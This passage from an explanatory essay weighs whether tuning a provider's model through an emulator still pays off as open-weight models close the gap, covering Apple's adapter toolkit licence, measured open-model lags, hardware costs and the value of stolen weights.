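Apple protects the weights mainly through an agreement. Developers have to join its developer programme and accept the toolkit's terms before downloading the toolkit. In a forum thread titled *backDeploy SystemLanguageModel.tokenCount*, one developer reports that the licence lets developers use the toolkit's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, only for training LoRA adapters. Such a term gives Apple grounds for a complaint against a developer who misuses the files, but it can't prevent copying. Apple may have found this acceptable because the model is small and already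 runs on its customers' devices.

Apple has since abandoned the arrangement. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers had to retrain theirs whenever Apple changed it. The last toolkit doesn't work with the version 27 operating systems, and in June 2026 a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed that Apple doesn't support adapters from that version on. OpenAI's clients face the same difficulty, and so would a client that used an emulator, because an adapter is useful only while the provider keeps its matching model available.

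### Tuning an open-weight model instead

A client that downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, tune it without showing anyone the data, and run it without sending out queries. The usual objection is that open models are weaker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a common index.

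On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

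Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide for a client, because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and the client's own task is in effect a private test.

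These studies all compare open models with the best proprietary models, but a client needs to compare open models with the proprietary models it can tune. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku is more than a year older. Going by the lags above, the best open models overtook both long ago. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, is a much stronger competitor.

Size is a more serious obstacle than age. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up over two terabytes at two bytes each, so few hospitals could tune it in-house. A client can rent the hardware or use a hosted service, such as the one described in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), but then its data leaves its premises again. Most clients that want to keep everything in-house would have to choose a smaller open model, such as the 31-billion-parameter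 version of Google's Gemma 4, and accept a larger gap.

### What a narrow lead does to the value of secret weights

When Xiao and colleagues published offsite-tuning in February 2023, clients had no open model comparable to the leading proprietary ones. Even Llama 2, which Meta released that July, averaged 39.9 on a set of benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With that gap, a client could lose several points by tuning on an imperfect emulator and still do much better than with an open model.

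Such losses matter more when the provider's model is only slightly better than open models. Suppose it would score four points higher on the client's task than an open model if both were tuned in the ordinary way. Uniform layer-drop left OPT-1.3B 3.4 points short of full fine-tuning. A loss of that size would reduce the client's advantage to 0.6 points, and the client would have to pay for every query and depend on the provider to keep the model running. ScaleOT and GradOT lost almost nothing on the same model, so they would preserve more of the lead, but they release more of the provider's weights.

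A narrow lead limits how long stolen weights are worth having. A thief who took Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had 64 days before a free model matched its score. If rebuilding missing layers took a month, almost half of that time would be gone. A company that wants a teacher for its own model can also use an open model instead of stealing one. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling.

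Stolen weights still keep some of their value. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the theft of an unreleased model could give a longer head start. A copy also helps an attacker find inputs that defeat the original, as Qaiss and colleagues showed with image classifiers. An open model with the same score would probably be less useful for that. An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

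An emulator of a general-purpose model would be most attractive to clients just after the model's release, when a leak would also do the most damage. If the provider waits until it has less to lose, clients may be able to download an equally good open model. An emulator makes more commercial sense for a specialised model with no open counterpart, such as one trained on medical records that nobody else holds. The provider's lead might then last for years, but a client that rebuilt the model would have something it couldn't get elsewhere.
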